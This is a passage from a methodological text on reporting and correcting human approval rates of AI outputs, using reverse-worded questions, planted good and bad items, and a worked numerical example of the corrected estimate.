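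Even when there is no right answer to check against, researchers can estimate yes-saying by using reverse-worded questions. They can also compare a quick approval with a more considered one. If 90% of people approve a meeting summary on sight and 75% still approve it after using it in a meeting, both figures are worth reporting. The 15-point drop may reflect what people learned by using the summary rather than false approval.

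### Reporting an approval rate

A developer who publishes an approval rate should report five things with it:

1. The exact question and answer options, with the result for the reversed question if there was one.
2. Which answer, if any, was preselected, and what happened if the reviewer did nothing.
3. How many items each reviewer had already seen, with separate approval rates for early and late items. Yu and colleagues found that approval of pull requests by the coding agent Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points between the earlier and later halves of people's reviews, which could easily hide a difference between two models.
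4. How many planted good and bad items reviewers approved, what was wrong with the bad ones, and whether the same people reviewed the ordinary items. A comparison of two models needs these figures for each model.
5. The original rate and the corrected range, with the method and its assumptions.

Suppose reviewers approve 91% of 2,000 ordinary outputs, 190 of 200 planted good ones, and 80 of 200 planted bad ones. Then h is 0.95, f is 0.40, and the corrected estimate of the share of ordinary outputs that are good is 93%, with a range of about 87% to 98%. The range should be wider if each reviewer rated many outputs.

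The developer should also show how the result changes if the planted faults were easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers approve 60% of bad outputs in ordinary work instead of 40%, the estimate falls to 89%. If h and f are so close that the range covers most of the scale, the developer should report the original rate with the results for the planted items and make no claim about the share of good outputs.
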